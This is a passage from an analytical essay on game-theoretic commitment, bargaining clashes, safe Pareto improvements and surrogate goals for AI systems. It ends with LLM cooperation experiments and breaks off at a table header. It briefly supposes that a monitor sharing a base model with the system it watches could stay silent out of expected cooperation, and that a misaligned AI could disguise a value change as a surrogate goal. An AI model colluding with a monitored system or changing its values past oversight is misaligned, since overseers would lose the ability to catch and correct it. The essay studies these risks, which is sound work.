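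But it does not always favour the best plan. Suppose Mary gets 4 instead of 1 when Peter keeps to himself. Peter's payoffs are the same as before, so the three steps still lead to (2, 2). But Mary would now rather be left alone. If she could choose a plan for Peter to foresee, she would plan to betray him, so that he would keep to himself and she would get 4. Perfect prediction does not let her choose this plan, because she can betray Peter only after he has trusted her, and he would not trust her if he foresaw betrayal. Mary therefore repays him, although she would gain more by betraying him once he has trusted her, and would also do better if she could plan in advance to betray him.

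In the threat game, perfect prediction likewise makes the threat ineffective. A Target that foresaw harm would give in, so harm after a refusal is ruled out as an outcome. The Target therefore refuses and gets 4. A resolute Threatener whose plan the Target could read would get 2 by planning to carry out the threat. Perfect prediction can therefore make a promise believable but not this threat, whereas resolute choice can make both believable.

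### Players who might give themselves away

A player may believe that others will notice if it changes its mind without believing that they can predict everything. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, call players translucent if they may believe that switching strategies would lead others to switch too. Ordinary game theory treats players as opaque and holds everyone else's strategy fixed when one player considers a change. Halpern and Pass drop that assumption, even for players who act at the same time.

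In their example, two firms must decide whether to sue each other. A firm gains a little by suing, say 1, and loses 20 if it is sued. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. If a firm believes that a leaked plan to sue would make the other sue as well, it will hold back when the chance of a leak is above 5 per cent. *Translucent Players* (2016) uses the same kind of belief, a probability that the other player detects a switch and responds to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player that expects the other to cooperate unless its own defection leaks would prefer to cooperate only if the probability of detection were at least one half.

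A translucent player can have reasons to play almost any strategy, because those reasons depend on what it believes would happen if it switched. Halpern and Pass show that the exceptions are strategies whose best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other strategy. Players can repeat this test on the strategies that remain, which may rule out more. For example, suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10. Both receive the lower number, and a player who names the higher one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 yields at most 1 and naming anything else yields at least 1.5, so nobody names 1. The same reasoning then rules out 2, and so on until only 10 remains.

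In the trust game, the test rules nothing out. Peter can reasonably trust Mary, because he might get 2 instead of the 1 he gets by keeping to himself, but he can also reasonably refuse.

### Choices with a common cause

*Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) defines the dependency equilibrium, which links the players' choices directly. It assigns a probability to every combination of actions. Each action a player might take must give that player the highest expected payoff, calculated from the probabilities of the other's actions given that the player takes it. A player's expectations about the other can therefore change with the action the player considers. In a correlated equilibrium they stay the same, so a player who considers ignoring a signal still expects the other to obey.

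In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players cooperate in two games out of seven, both defect in three, and only one cooperates in the other two, with each player equally likely to be the cooperator. When a player cooperates, the other does too two times out of three, so cooperating averages 2. When a player defects, the other cooperates one time in four, and defecting also averages 2. This is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

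Mutual cooperation with probability 1 is also a dependency equilibrium, but the definition then requires an expected payoff for defecting, even though neither player ever defects. Spohn therefore gives mutual defection a tiny probability and lets it shrink towards zero. Throughout, a player who cooperates can expect 3 and one who defects can expect 1. The same method works for any pair of actions that gives both players at least what they get in some Nash equilibrium.

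Spohn first put the idea aside because he doubted it made sense. If each player's choice depends on the other's, the two choices seem to cause each other, which is impossible. He later answered that the choices can be correlated through a common cause. Each player's action results from its beliefs, desires and intentions, and the same earlier events may have shaped these in both players. A player has a reason to cooperate if it maintains this correlation, but defects if it breaks it.

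Copied software gives agents a clearer common cause for acting alike than people usually have. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) mentions AI systems built on the same base model, and systems that separately reach similar solutions to a task. The paper studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent treats its own inclination to cooperate as evidence of what similar agents will do, without reading their code or receiving a similarity score.

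Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best given what it believes about itself, the others and the links between them. The proof assumes that the possibilities the agents consider include the true one. The most general of these agents consider every computable world, so no real system could fully implement them. But if real systems reasoned in a similar way, a monitor built on the same base model as the system it watched might stay silent because it expected that system to cooperate too. This could happen even if both systems' means of commitment were removed.

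The concepts agree that trust is possible but differ about threats. The table shows the outcomes they allow when nobody randomises:

| | Trust game | Threat game |
|---|---|---|
| Subgame perfection | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Resolute second player whose plan the first can read | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Perfect prediction equilibrium | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Equilibrium of translucent players | 1, 1 or 2, 2 | 2, 2 or 4, 0 |
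| Dependency equilibrium | 1, 1 or 2, 2 | 2, 2 or 4, 0 |

### Why Mary would repay, and why Peter would believe it

Critics can accept that Mary is better off being trustworthy and still ask why she should repay Peter once he has trusted her, since betraying him would then raise her payoff by 1. The second step in Gauthier's argument does not follow from the first, because a disposition can be worth having even if some of the actions it leads to are not worth taking.

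Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle illustrates the difficulty. A billionaire will pay someone $1 million if, at midnight, that person intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness. The money arrives before the afternoon, so by then the person seems to have no reason to drink. But someone who foresees this cannot sincerely intend to drink, and so gets nothing. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation*, argues that drinking can be rational for an agent that includes its own present and future decisions in its causal model.

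Defenders of resolute choice can add that an agent that reopens every plan does worse by its own standards. That is a good reason to become resolute, but critics will reply that it is not a reason to repay Peter now. This dispute matters less for predicting AI systems than it does in philosophy, because an analyst needs to know whether Mary will repay, even if repaying would be irrational. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) argues that Gauthier does not specify a mechanism by which people would come to constrain themselves. For an AI system, training could be that mechanism.

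Peter also needs some evidence of Mary's disposition, which he cannot see. If he knows only what share of people in her position repay, he should trust her when that share is above one half. But then her own disposition does not affect his decision, so she would gain by being a betrayer. Gauthier answered that people can partly discern one another's dispositions.

How readable agents must be depends on the payoffs. Suppose Peter trusts Mary with probability *s* if she would repay him and *t* if she would betray him. Her expected payoff is 1 + *s* if she would repay him and 1 + 2*t* if she would betray him, so she does better by being trustworthy only if *s* is more than twice *t*. If Peter is equally good at recognising trustworthy and untrustworthy partners and acts on his judgement, he must be right more than two-thirds of the time. AI systems may have no involuntary signals like blushing,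 so this accuracy would have to come from inspection, a track record or knowledge of how the other system was trained.

### Commitment under another name?

If a designer made Mary trustworthy so that people would trust her, her disposition looks like a commitment the designer made on her behalf. The Kohlberg-Mertens reply then applies, and the analyst can add the designer's choice to the game tree.

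Sometimes a more detailed game tree explains cooperation without commitment or a new concept of rationality. In an example from *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments*, two prisoners facing a Prisoner's Dilemma share a lawyer. The lawyer advises each to stay silent unless the other has already confessed, and tells them nothing else. Suppose each thinks he is equally likely to be asked first or second. With the payoffs used here, a prisoner who confesses gets 1 if he was first, because the other then confesses too, and 5 if he was second. The average is 3, the same as for staying silent, so neither gains by confessing. The apparent link between their choices comes from the order of moves and what each prisoner knows.

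Halpern and Pass doubt that a larger tree would work as well for translucent players. It would have to include each player's response to a leak, leaks of those responses, and so on without end. The analyst would also have to specify how likely each leak is, and what it means for a player to intend an action that they may change after learning of the other's plans.

Spohn distinguishes his theory from commitment because he hopes to explain cooperation without outside enforcement. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had obtained cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by adding earlier moves in which one player commits to cooperate if the other does, and the other then commits to cooperate. Their players keep these commitments because some external mechanism lowers the payoff of anyone who breaks them.

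The distinction also matters in practice. A developer can remove a device, but a disposition is part of how the system makes all its decisions. A device also works whatever Mary believes about Peter, whereas she loses some of her reasons for repaying him if she learns that he chose by tossing a coin. Her choice is then no evidence about his, so neither a foreseen plan nor a common cause gives her a reason to repay. If she still repays him, it is more likely because she values fairness or has a fixed habit of repaying.

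### Rejected offers

In Ultimatum Game experiments, which go back to 1982, people who reject unfair offers in effect carry out a costly threat without a device. Suppose the players are dividing $10 in whole dollars. A responder who rejects $1 gives up a dollar, but if the proposer knows in advance that she will reject anything below $4, he does best to offer her $4. She can therefore gain from her disposition to reject low offers, as a resolute Threatener gains from his.

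Perfect prediction equilibrium does not explain the rejections. A proposer who foresaw that the responder would reject an offer could make a different one, so the equilibrium rules out rejection. Once small differences break the ties between rejected offers, it predicts that the proposer offers $1 and the responder accepts, as subgame perfection does.

Resolute planning is also a doubtful explanation when strangers play once. The proposer knows something about people in general but nothing about this responder, so her plan cannot raise his offer. A dislike of unfair treatment, which would change her payoffs, or a habit formed where reputation matters fits the behaviour better. An experimenter can test these explanations by letting a random device choose the division. A responder who objects to the low share itself would still reject it, while one who wants to punish a greedy proposer would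 have no reason to.

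## Too many equilibria and incompatible commitments

Most solution concepts that allow commitment make less specific predictions than subgame perfection does. Under the folk theorems, almost any outcome that gives every player at least their payoff floor is an equilibrium, so an analyst learns that cooperation is possible but not whether to expect it.

When there are many equilibria, an AI system choosing a commitment has to guess which one the other system expects. If the two guess differently, they may bind themselves to demands that cannot both be met.

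### Dividing 100

Suppose two AI systems must divide 100 units of a resource, and each commits to demand either 60 or 40 without seeing the other's choice. If both demand 40, they share the remaining 20 and get 50 each. If both demand 60, neither can back down, and the conflict destroys the resource:

| | Other demands 60 | Other demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **Demand 40** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

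In two of the three Nash equilibria, one system demands 60 and the other demands 40. In the third, both choose at random. If the other side demands 60 with probability *p*, demanding 60 yields 60(1 − *p*) on average and demanding 40 yields 50 − 10*p*. These are equal when *p* is one fifth. Each side then gets 48 on average, which is 2 less than an equal share, because 4 per cent of the time both demand 60 and get nothing.

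Subgame perfection removes none of the three equilibria, since the systems choose simultaneously. Letting them submit programs that read each other adds more. A side that knows the other will demand 60 can still get 40, so neither side can push the other below 40, and every division that gives each side between 40 and 60 becomes an equilibrium. Some very wasteful plans also become equilibria, such as a shared lottery that tells both programs to demand 60 one time in five and 40 otherwise. Each side would average 40, and neither could gain by submitting a different program.

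Players who misjudge each other may not reach any of these equilibria. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) therefore uses a weaker concept, subjective equilibrium, in which each player does what is best given its own beliefs, which may be wrong. In the paper's example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting. The first side gets a payoff of 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, the second side gets the reverse, and each side gets 1 from slot 3. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both sides get 0.

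Suppose each assistant thinks the other's program probably insists on its own favourite slot but gives way to any program that never yields. Each assistant's best reply is then a program that never yields. Both submit one, so they choose different slots and the meeting does not take place, even though both could have made conditional commitments and each chose sensibly given its beliefs.

### Ways to choose an equilibrium

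A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one division from those available, given what each side gets if they fail to agree. John Nash's solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. In the division of 100, both rules give each side 50.

The rules can give different divisions when the sides differ. Suppose the first system can use at most 50 units and the second can use all 100. The product of the gains is largest when each gets 50, so Nash's rule again divides the resource equally. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the second system twice as much as the first, about 67 units to 33, because the most it could gain is twice as large. Designers could defend either rule as fair, but if the first system commits to Nash's rule and the second to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, they demand 50 and about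 67 units, which add up to more than the 100 available.

The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda suggests that an agent commit to carrying out its threat only if the other agent refuses a particular split, chosen so that both would get more than in the mixed equilibrium. In the division of 100, any split that gives each side more than 48 would qualify. The agenda calls this mechanism brittle, because a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal fails if the agents use different bargaining solutions or estimate the payoffs slightly differently. It also fails if both sides are so optimistic that no split can satisfy them, as when each expects to get 60 by holding out.

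Robustness tests do not single out one equilibrium either. All three equilibria fail Rosenthal's test, which requires that neither player could gain by moving first and committing to a demand. The side that gets 40 could have had 60 by committing first, and in the mixed equilibrium either side could have had 60 instead of 48. Requiring an equilibrium to survive occasional mistakes rules out too little, because both equilibria without randomising survive. A small chance that the other side makes a mistake does not make it worth changing one's own demand.

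Evolutionary selection does not prevent clashes either. Suppose pairs of systems drawn from a large population play the division game, and nothing distinguishes one side from the other. When 10 per cent of the population demands 60, demanding 60 earns 54 on average and demanding 40 earns 49, so the share demanding 60 grows. When 30 per cent demand 60, the averages are 42 and 47, so the share falls. The population settles at the mixed equilibrium, where one fifth demand 60 and some pairs still clash.

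If the systems can see a difference between them, such as which one held the resource first, the population can settle on a convention that gives the holder 60, or just as well on the reverse, depending on how it started. In the population simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, cooperation won because both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma gain from it. But in the division game, the two peaceful equilibria favour different sides. Selection also needs many encounters, whereas two powerful AI systems might have only one serious dispute.

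*Commitment Design* (Xiong 2018, preliminary draft) changes the procedure for committing instead of the solution concept. In each round of its protocol, the players announce commitments in a fixed order and then vote on them. If everyone accepts, the commitments take effect. Otherwise the players go on to the next round, or play without commitments if that was the last round.

Any player can veto the first round and get what the remaining rounds would bring, so an extra round never lowers a payoff. Xiong proves that an extra round raises payoffs as long as the outcome is inefficient. Payoffs cannot rise forever, so with enough rounds the outcome is efficient. This holds for every subgame perfect equilibrium if, whenever one player is indifferent between two outcomes, all the others are too. Without that condition, it holds for at least one equilibrium.

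The protocol prevents waste, but the division still depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. When two sides use a single round of the protocol to divide 100 and both expect the mixed equilibrium if talks fail, each vetoes any division that gives it less than 48, so only the equal division can pass. If both expect the first side to get 60 when talks fail, the first side vetoes the equal division. The protocol also needs an authority that can make everyone follow the procedure and severely punish anyone who breaks a commitment.

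### Racing to commit

Without an agreed rule, either side can try to determine the outcome by committing first. A side that visibly locks in a demand of 60 leaves the other a choice between 40 and nothing, so committing first is worth 20 more than going second. Kokotajlo argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) that this advantage could push AI systems to commit before they have thought carefully.

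His argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent makes a threat whenever it expects the victim to give in, and gives in to credible threats itself, even if the other side created the danger on purpose. Which agent moves first depends on what each has learned about the other by the time it commits, not on when it commits, so an agent that predicts a rival's future commitment and adapts to it has in effect moved second.

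The worst result comes when both sides commit without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above Nash's solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead. When they meet years later, they are locked into war. With the numbers above, the dispute is between a demand for 50 and a demand for 67.

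Slow verification has the same effect. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If verification takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's commitment. Suppose each AI locks in its demand at a random moment during one day, unless it has already seen the other do so, and verification takes an hour. They then clash about 8 per cent of the time, and if a clash leaves both with nothing, each averages 45.9 per cent of the resource. An AI that always accepted its rival's demand would get only 40 per cent, so each would still do better by trying to commit first.

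One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that people are poor at binding themselves, whereas an AI system could alter its own code, and that some AI systems might be harder to retaliate against or have little reputation to protect. Another objection is that a sufficiently capable system might see the danger and wait. He replies that agents would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each would benefit individually from committing earlier. He describes his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held".

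The argument depends on the second mover yielding. A rival gains nothing by racing to commit first against a system known to ignore such commitments, like the Target that ignores all evidence of a device. Two such systems could still clash if they disagreed about which demands were reasonable.

The economist Vincent Crawford had modelled this danger earlier, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), where two bargainers commit themselves before they know how costly it will be to back down. In the division of 100, a side that backs down while the other stands firm gets 40 minus this cost. If both costs turn out to be above 40, neither side backs down, even though committing may have been reasonable for each at the time.

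Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), studied bargainers who can try to commit at a small cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* below 1, they predict that both sides will try to commit and will clash with probability *q*², because a committed side can demand nearly everything. Committing brings a side 100 instead of 50 when the opponent's attempt has failed. If the opponent has locked in a demand for all 100, giving in is worth no more than a clash, so committing loses only its small cost. With a 90 per cent success rate, the sides clash 81 per cent of the time and each averages 9.5 before costs. Clashes are much rarer when demands stop at 60, because giving in is still worth 40.

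The Center on Long-Term Risk explains why making commitments revocable may not prevent clashes. Each AI could commit to demand 60 unless it verified that the other had also committed to 60, in which case it would demand 40. But an AI might reason that if the other sees it will back down, the other will make a high demand, so it is better to commit unconditionally.

In the division of 100, two sides that both made revocable commitments would get 50 each. If one side's commitment were revocable and the other's unconditional, the first would get 40 and the second 60. If both committed unconditionally, both would still get nothing. These payoffs match the original game, with the revocable commitment replacing the demand for 40, so the mixed equilibrium is also the same. Each side would commit unconditionally one time in five, and the two would clash 4 per cent of the time.

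### Softening the clash

Sauerberg and Oesterheld call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem" in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2026). If they are right, players may do better to accept that their commitments will sometimes clash and make those clashes less harmful.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for players who have representatives play a game for them. The players must be sure that the changed game will turn out at least as well for everyone as the original would have, but they don't need to know how their representatives will play or to assign probabilities to the possible outcomes.

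In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each leaves the decision to a commission. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and it can raise an army or not. A country without an army loses badly to one that has an army, so both commissions would raise one by default:

| | Other demands | Other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

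If both countries make demands, they go to war. If neither had an army, each would get a payoff of 1 when both make demands, and the payoffs of the other three outcomes would not change. So the countries instruct their commissions not to raise an army, and to treat the outcome where both make demands as if its payoff were still −3. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one, because otherwise a country could cheat and invade.

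The commissions now face the same choice with the same payoffs, so Oesterheld and Conitzer expect them to make the same demands as before. But when both demand the desert, which would have led to war, each country now gets 1. If the commissions play the mixed equilibrium, each demands the desert with probability 1/4, so both do with probability 1/16. Avoiding war in that case raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

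The argument assumes that representatives ignore options that are always worse than some alternative, and that they play two games alike if the games differ only in labels or in the scale of the payoffs. These assumptions are much weaker than a prediction of which equilibrium the representatives will play. The argument also needs a reason for the players to compare the new instructions only with the default ones, since some third set might be better for one of them than either. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits Oesterheld with raising this problem.

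### Why demands must not respond

The division of 100 shows why the commissions are told to treat a harmless outcome as a war. Suppose the two AI systems find a way to rescue part of the resource after a clash, so that each gets 20 instead of 0. If each still demands 60 one time in five, they clash in 4 per cent of cases, and each side's expected payoff rises from 48 to 48.8.

But a cheaper clash makes a high demand more attractive. If the systems choose their demands afresh, a demand of 60 yields 60(1 − *p*) + 20*p*, while a demand of 40 still yields 50 − 10*p*. These are equal when *p* is one third. The systems then clash one time in nine, and each expects only 46.7, which is less than before they softened the clash. A softer clash still would make matters worse:

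| Each side's payoff in a clash | Expected payoff if demands stay the same | Chance of demanding 60 if chosen afresh | Expected payoff if chosen afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 1 in 5 | 48 |
| 20 | 48.8 | 1 in 3 | 46.7 |
| 40 | 49.6 | Certain | 40 |

In the last row, a side that demands 60 gets 40 at worst, which is what it would get by giving in. Both sides therefore always demand 60 and end up with 40. A safe Pareto improvement has to make the clash less harmful while the systems go on bargaining as if it were as bad as before. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a change that keeps demands the same avoids both higher demands, which would make conflict more likely, and lower ones, which would make a side easier to exploit.

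### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. An agent adopts a new goal so that others will threaten this goal instead of what the agent really values. In the threat game, a Target that refuses gets −4 if the Threatener carries out the threat. Suppose the Target hands its decisions to a representative that regards the destruction of some worthless object as just as bad as the original harm. Destroying the object would lower the Threatener's payoff by 0.9 instead of 1, so the Threatener prefers to threaten the object.

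The representative gives in as often as the Target would have, and the Threatener gains as much as before from successful threats. The payoffs differ only when a threat fails and the Threatener carries it out. The Target then loses an object it never valued, so its real payoff is 4 instead of −4, and the Threatener loses 0.9 instead of 1. If one case in ten ended this way, the Target would gain 0.8 on average.

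The Threatener has to believe that the representative will really treat the object this way. If the representative ignored threats to the object, the Threatener would go back to threatening what the Target values. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda notes that AI systems are unlikely to have easily identifiable goals, so they might have to show the new goal through their actions, which could interfere with their real aims. An agent might also protect its surrogate goal with another surrogate goal. If each new one has to be a little more attractive to threaten than the last, the agent could end up giving away much more than it intended.

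The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an agent could get the same effect without changing its values. It would only need a policy of conceding to threats against the object exactly as often as it would have conceded to the original threats.

### When each side would agree to the change

A change that leaves both sides better off after a clash may still not appeal to each of them in advance. A side might worry that being willing to soften the clash would weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues examine when players in a program game would adopt such a change of their own accord. Their solution adds a renegotiation routine to a player's original program, which they call its default:

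1. The program checks whether the opponent's program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If the result is inefficient, each program names an outcome that is at least as good for both sides. If they name the same outcome, they carry it out. If not, they do what their defaults would have done.

The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor, with one demanding 50 per cent of the influence and the other 80 per cent. If negotiations fail, both will try to seize power, and one will also trigger a doomsday device. With renegotiation, the AIs would make the same demands and still try to seize power, but neither would trigger the device.

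DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player prefers some program of this kind to its default if it is certain that the other side won't punish it for being able to renegotiate. This means that whenever renegotiation fails, the opponent must act exactly as it would have against the default, so the player loses nothing in that case and gains when renegotiation succeeds. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that nobody has much reason to punish a program that behaves no differently towards them. The proof also assumes that a player adds the renegotiation routine if it expects to do equally well with or without it.

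The programs still have to name the same outcome, which could restart the original dispute. After two demands of 60, each side might insist on an improvement that gives it 60 and the other 40. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept, depending on the other's program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

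This gives each side a guaranteed minimum, the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In the division of 100, the minimum is 40. A side risks little by accepting outcomes that raise the other to 40 but no further, because the other would have got 40 anyway by conceding. The proof assumes that the other side will not respond by rejecting outcomes it would otherwise have accepted. If both sides add outcomes that raise the other to 40 to the sets they accept, the sets overlap and both get at least 40.

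Repeated renegotiation cannot guarantee much more than the minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues construct beliefs under which each side expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round. Both sides therefore make only tiny concessions and end up barely above the minimum, however many rounds there are.

The value of the guarantee depends on how much each side can demand. If each could demand all 100, the lowest payoff in an efficient outcome would be 0, the same as in a clash, so the guarantee would add nothing. It is valuable when fighting is worse than surrendering, as in many wars.

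The theorem also does not determine what the defaults will be. It compares programs while holding each player's beliefs about its opponent fixed. But if both sides know they will each get 40 from a clash, the last row of the table suggests they may both build defaults that always demand 60. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It expects counterparts to agree to renegotiate only if doing so does not encourage higher demands.

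The organisation has two candidate definitions of this condition. Participation independence requires that an agent's demand not depend on whether the other side takes part in the change. Foreknowledge independence requires that the demand not depend on whether the agent expected the other side to take part. A program that demands 60 from everyone satisfies the first condition, since it treats all opponents alike, but it violates the second if its designer chose the high demand because they expected most opponents to renegotiate. The second condition is harder to check because it concerns the designer's reasons as well as the program's behaviour.

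### Keeping the option open

The order in which an AI system makes its commitments may matter. If it adopts a surrogate goal before choosing its demands, it has a stake in any threats that follow, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that if the system instead fixes its demands first and then delegates to a successor with a surrogate goal, the demands would come from an agent with no stake in those threats. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

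The organisation lists other gaps in the theory. DiGiovanni and colleagues' result assumes that the players submit programs simultaneously, and it might not hold if one side moved first. It also relies on assumptions about the players' beliefs and on each player being able to verify what the other would have done in situations that never arose. How an AI system thinks about decision theory could affect whether it wants to use a safe Pareto improvement.

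Developers could also rule out these improvements by accident. For example, they might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult anyone. Such an exception would need careful wording, since a misaligned system might describe an unwanted change to its values as a surrogate goal. The organisation expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but is not confident enough to rely on this.

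### Promises that others can check afterwards

Surrogate goals and special instructions to representatives require others to see how an agent makes its decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for safe Pareto improvements that need only promises whose breach would be visible in the players' actions. Courts or a player's reputation can enforce such promises, and the players still make their own decisions.

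The simplest promise is to give up an option. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract. Alice can hide loopholes in it, so Bob insists on a simple contract. This makes the loopholes less harmful but is worse for both than a flexible contract. If Alice credibly promises not to use loopholes, Bob no longer has a reason to insist on a simple contract. If he then accepts a flexible one, each player's payoff rises by exactly 1 whatever they demand on the other terms, so neither has to predict how the rest of the negotiation will go.

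Another method replaces the real dispute with a token game, in which the players write down actions that have no effect in themselves. They promise in advance to turn each pair of written actions into a particular real outcome, or into a lottery between real outcomes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example is a dispute between two countries over a newly navigable seaway. Each can send its navy or make a diplomatic announcement, and the token game changes the payoffs like this:

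| | Original dispute | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both make announcements | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original payoff plus 2, so the countries have the same incentives in both games and should write down the actions they would otherwise have taken. Neither country is worse off in any row. The higher payoffs come from outcomes that the countries would not reach by themselves, in which both claim the whole seaway and only one sends its navy. The promise still allows some violence, because if both write that they will send their navies, a coin toss decides whether they fight or both make announcements. Each then gets −4 on average.

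A token game cannot help in the division of 100. The three peaceful outcomes already use up the whole resource, so no translation could improve on them for both sides. A translation that left those outcomes unchanged and improved only the clash would change the players' incentives, and their demands could change too, as they did when a clash brought 20.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider players who can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, and who jointly promise to turn that default into a particular outcome. A safe Pareto improvement then exists whenever the original game still has an inefficient outcome after options that are always worse are removed. The division of 100 meets this condition. If both sides would demand 60 by default, they could promise to turn those demands into 20 each, or even 50 each. But each side would have to prove what it would have demanded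 without the promise, which requires insight into its decision-making that the other two methods don't require.

Finding a suitable promise can also be hard. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether the players can obtain a safe Pareto improvement by giving up options is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. There is an efficient method for token games that use lotteries.

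The same reasoning can guide someone who chooses the game without playing it. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) consider a principal who picks a game for a group of agents and wants a result that is good for one player, all players or the principal. For example, a developer might compare two schemes for AI systems to monitor each other. If each likely outcome of the first scheme corresponds to a safer outcome of the second, the developer can choose the second without knowing which equilibrium the systems will reach.

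### Bargaining without an equilibrium

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) proposes a framework that does not assume players reach any equilibrium. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, first prepare to bargain. Bargaining begins once each knows which program the other has committed to. The programs then exchange demands and state what they will do if the demands are incompatible.

Most of the strategy happens before bargaining begins. At any moment in that period, an agent can commit to some restriction on its program, such as never accepting less than half, or open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments. It can also prepare instead, for example by thinking more or developing better ways to commit. Players in a program game submit complete programs simultaneously, but Alice and Bob can commit in stages, and their abilities may change along the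 way.

In a commitment race, a player can defend itself by closing the channel through which it would learn of the other player's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet make it credible. Bob could lock in a high demand before she is ready, but he has less reason to if he can see that she has closed the channel. The tactic is risky because Bob might do the same, and both could then commit to incompatible demands.

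Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency can support cooperation but may also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

DiGiovanni's model leaves out private information, doubtful commitments, reputation and the choices of the AIs' developers. He doesn't expect the first two to change which measures against conflict are most promising. Reputation could matter more, since it is one of the main reasons people resist threats. The model also has no fixed probability of a clash, because Alice and Bob can be wrong about each other. In the division of 100, the 4 per cent figure holds only if each side correctly believes that the other will demand 60 one time in five. If each is confident that the other will settle for 40, both demand 60 and a clash is certain.

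## What language models do when they can commit

Since 2025, researchers have had language models play several of the games that theorists use to study commitment. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared arrangements for sustaining cooperation, which they believe no one had done before. Six models played the same games with and without these arrangements and made more than 50,000 decisions.

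### Six models, four games and four mechanisms

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (both on a low reasoning setting), Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning (counted as two models), the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. To make it harder for models to repeat textbook answers, they did not name the games and labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on. Each model gave a probability for every action, and software drew an action at random using those probabilities.

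The main results come from four games:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0.
- In a trust game with simultaneous moves, each player gets 10 if the first invests and the second shares the returns, and 4 if neither does. If the first invests and the second keeps everything, they get 0 and 20.
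- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Undercutting by 1 therefore pays at every price above 2.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep one point or contribute it. The contributions grow by half and everyone shares them equally, so each gets 1.5 if all contribute, but a lone holdout gets 2.

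Tewolde and colleagues combined each game with each of four mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players met again and saw their last three rounds. The researchers told the players that each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, but ran 15 rounds and gave the later ones less weight. Under reputation, players changed partners every round. The simple form showed them their partner's recent games, and the full form also showed them the recent games of their partner's earlier partners, and so on.

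For mediation, each model designed a mediator by specifying what the mediator would play for the players who signed up, depending on how many did. The models then voted for every proposal they approved of, and each decided whether to sign up with the winning mediator. The models proposed and voted on contracts in the same way. Each contract set payments between players based on their actions, and it took effect only if every player accepted it.

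The table gives average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate:

| | No mechanism | Repetition | Simple reputation | Full reputation | Mediation | Contracting |
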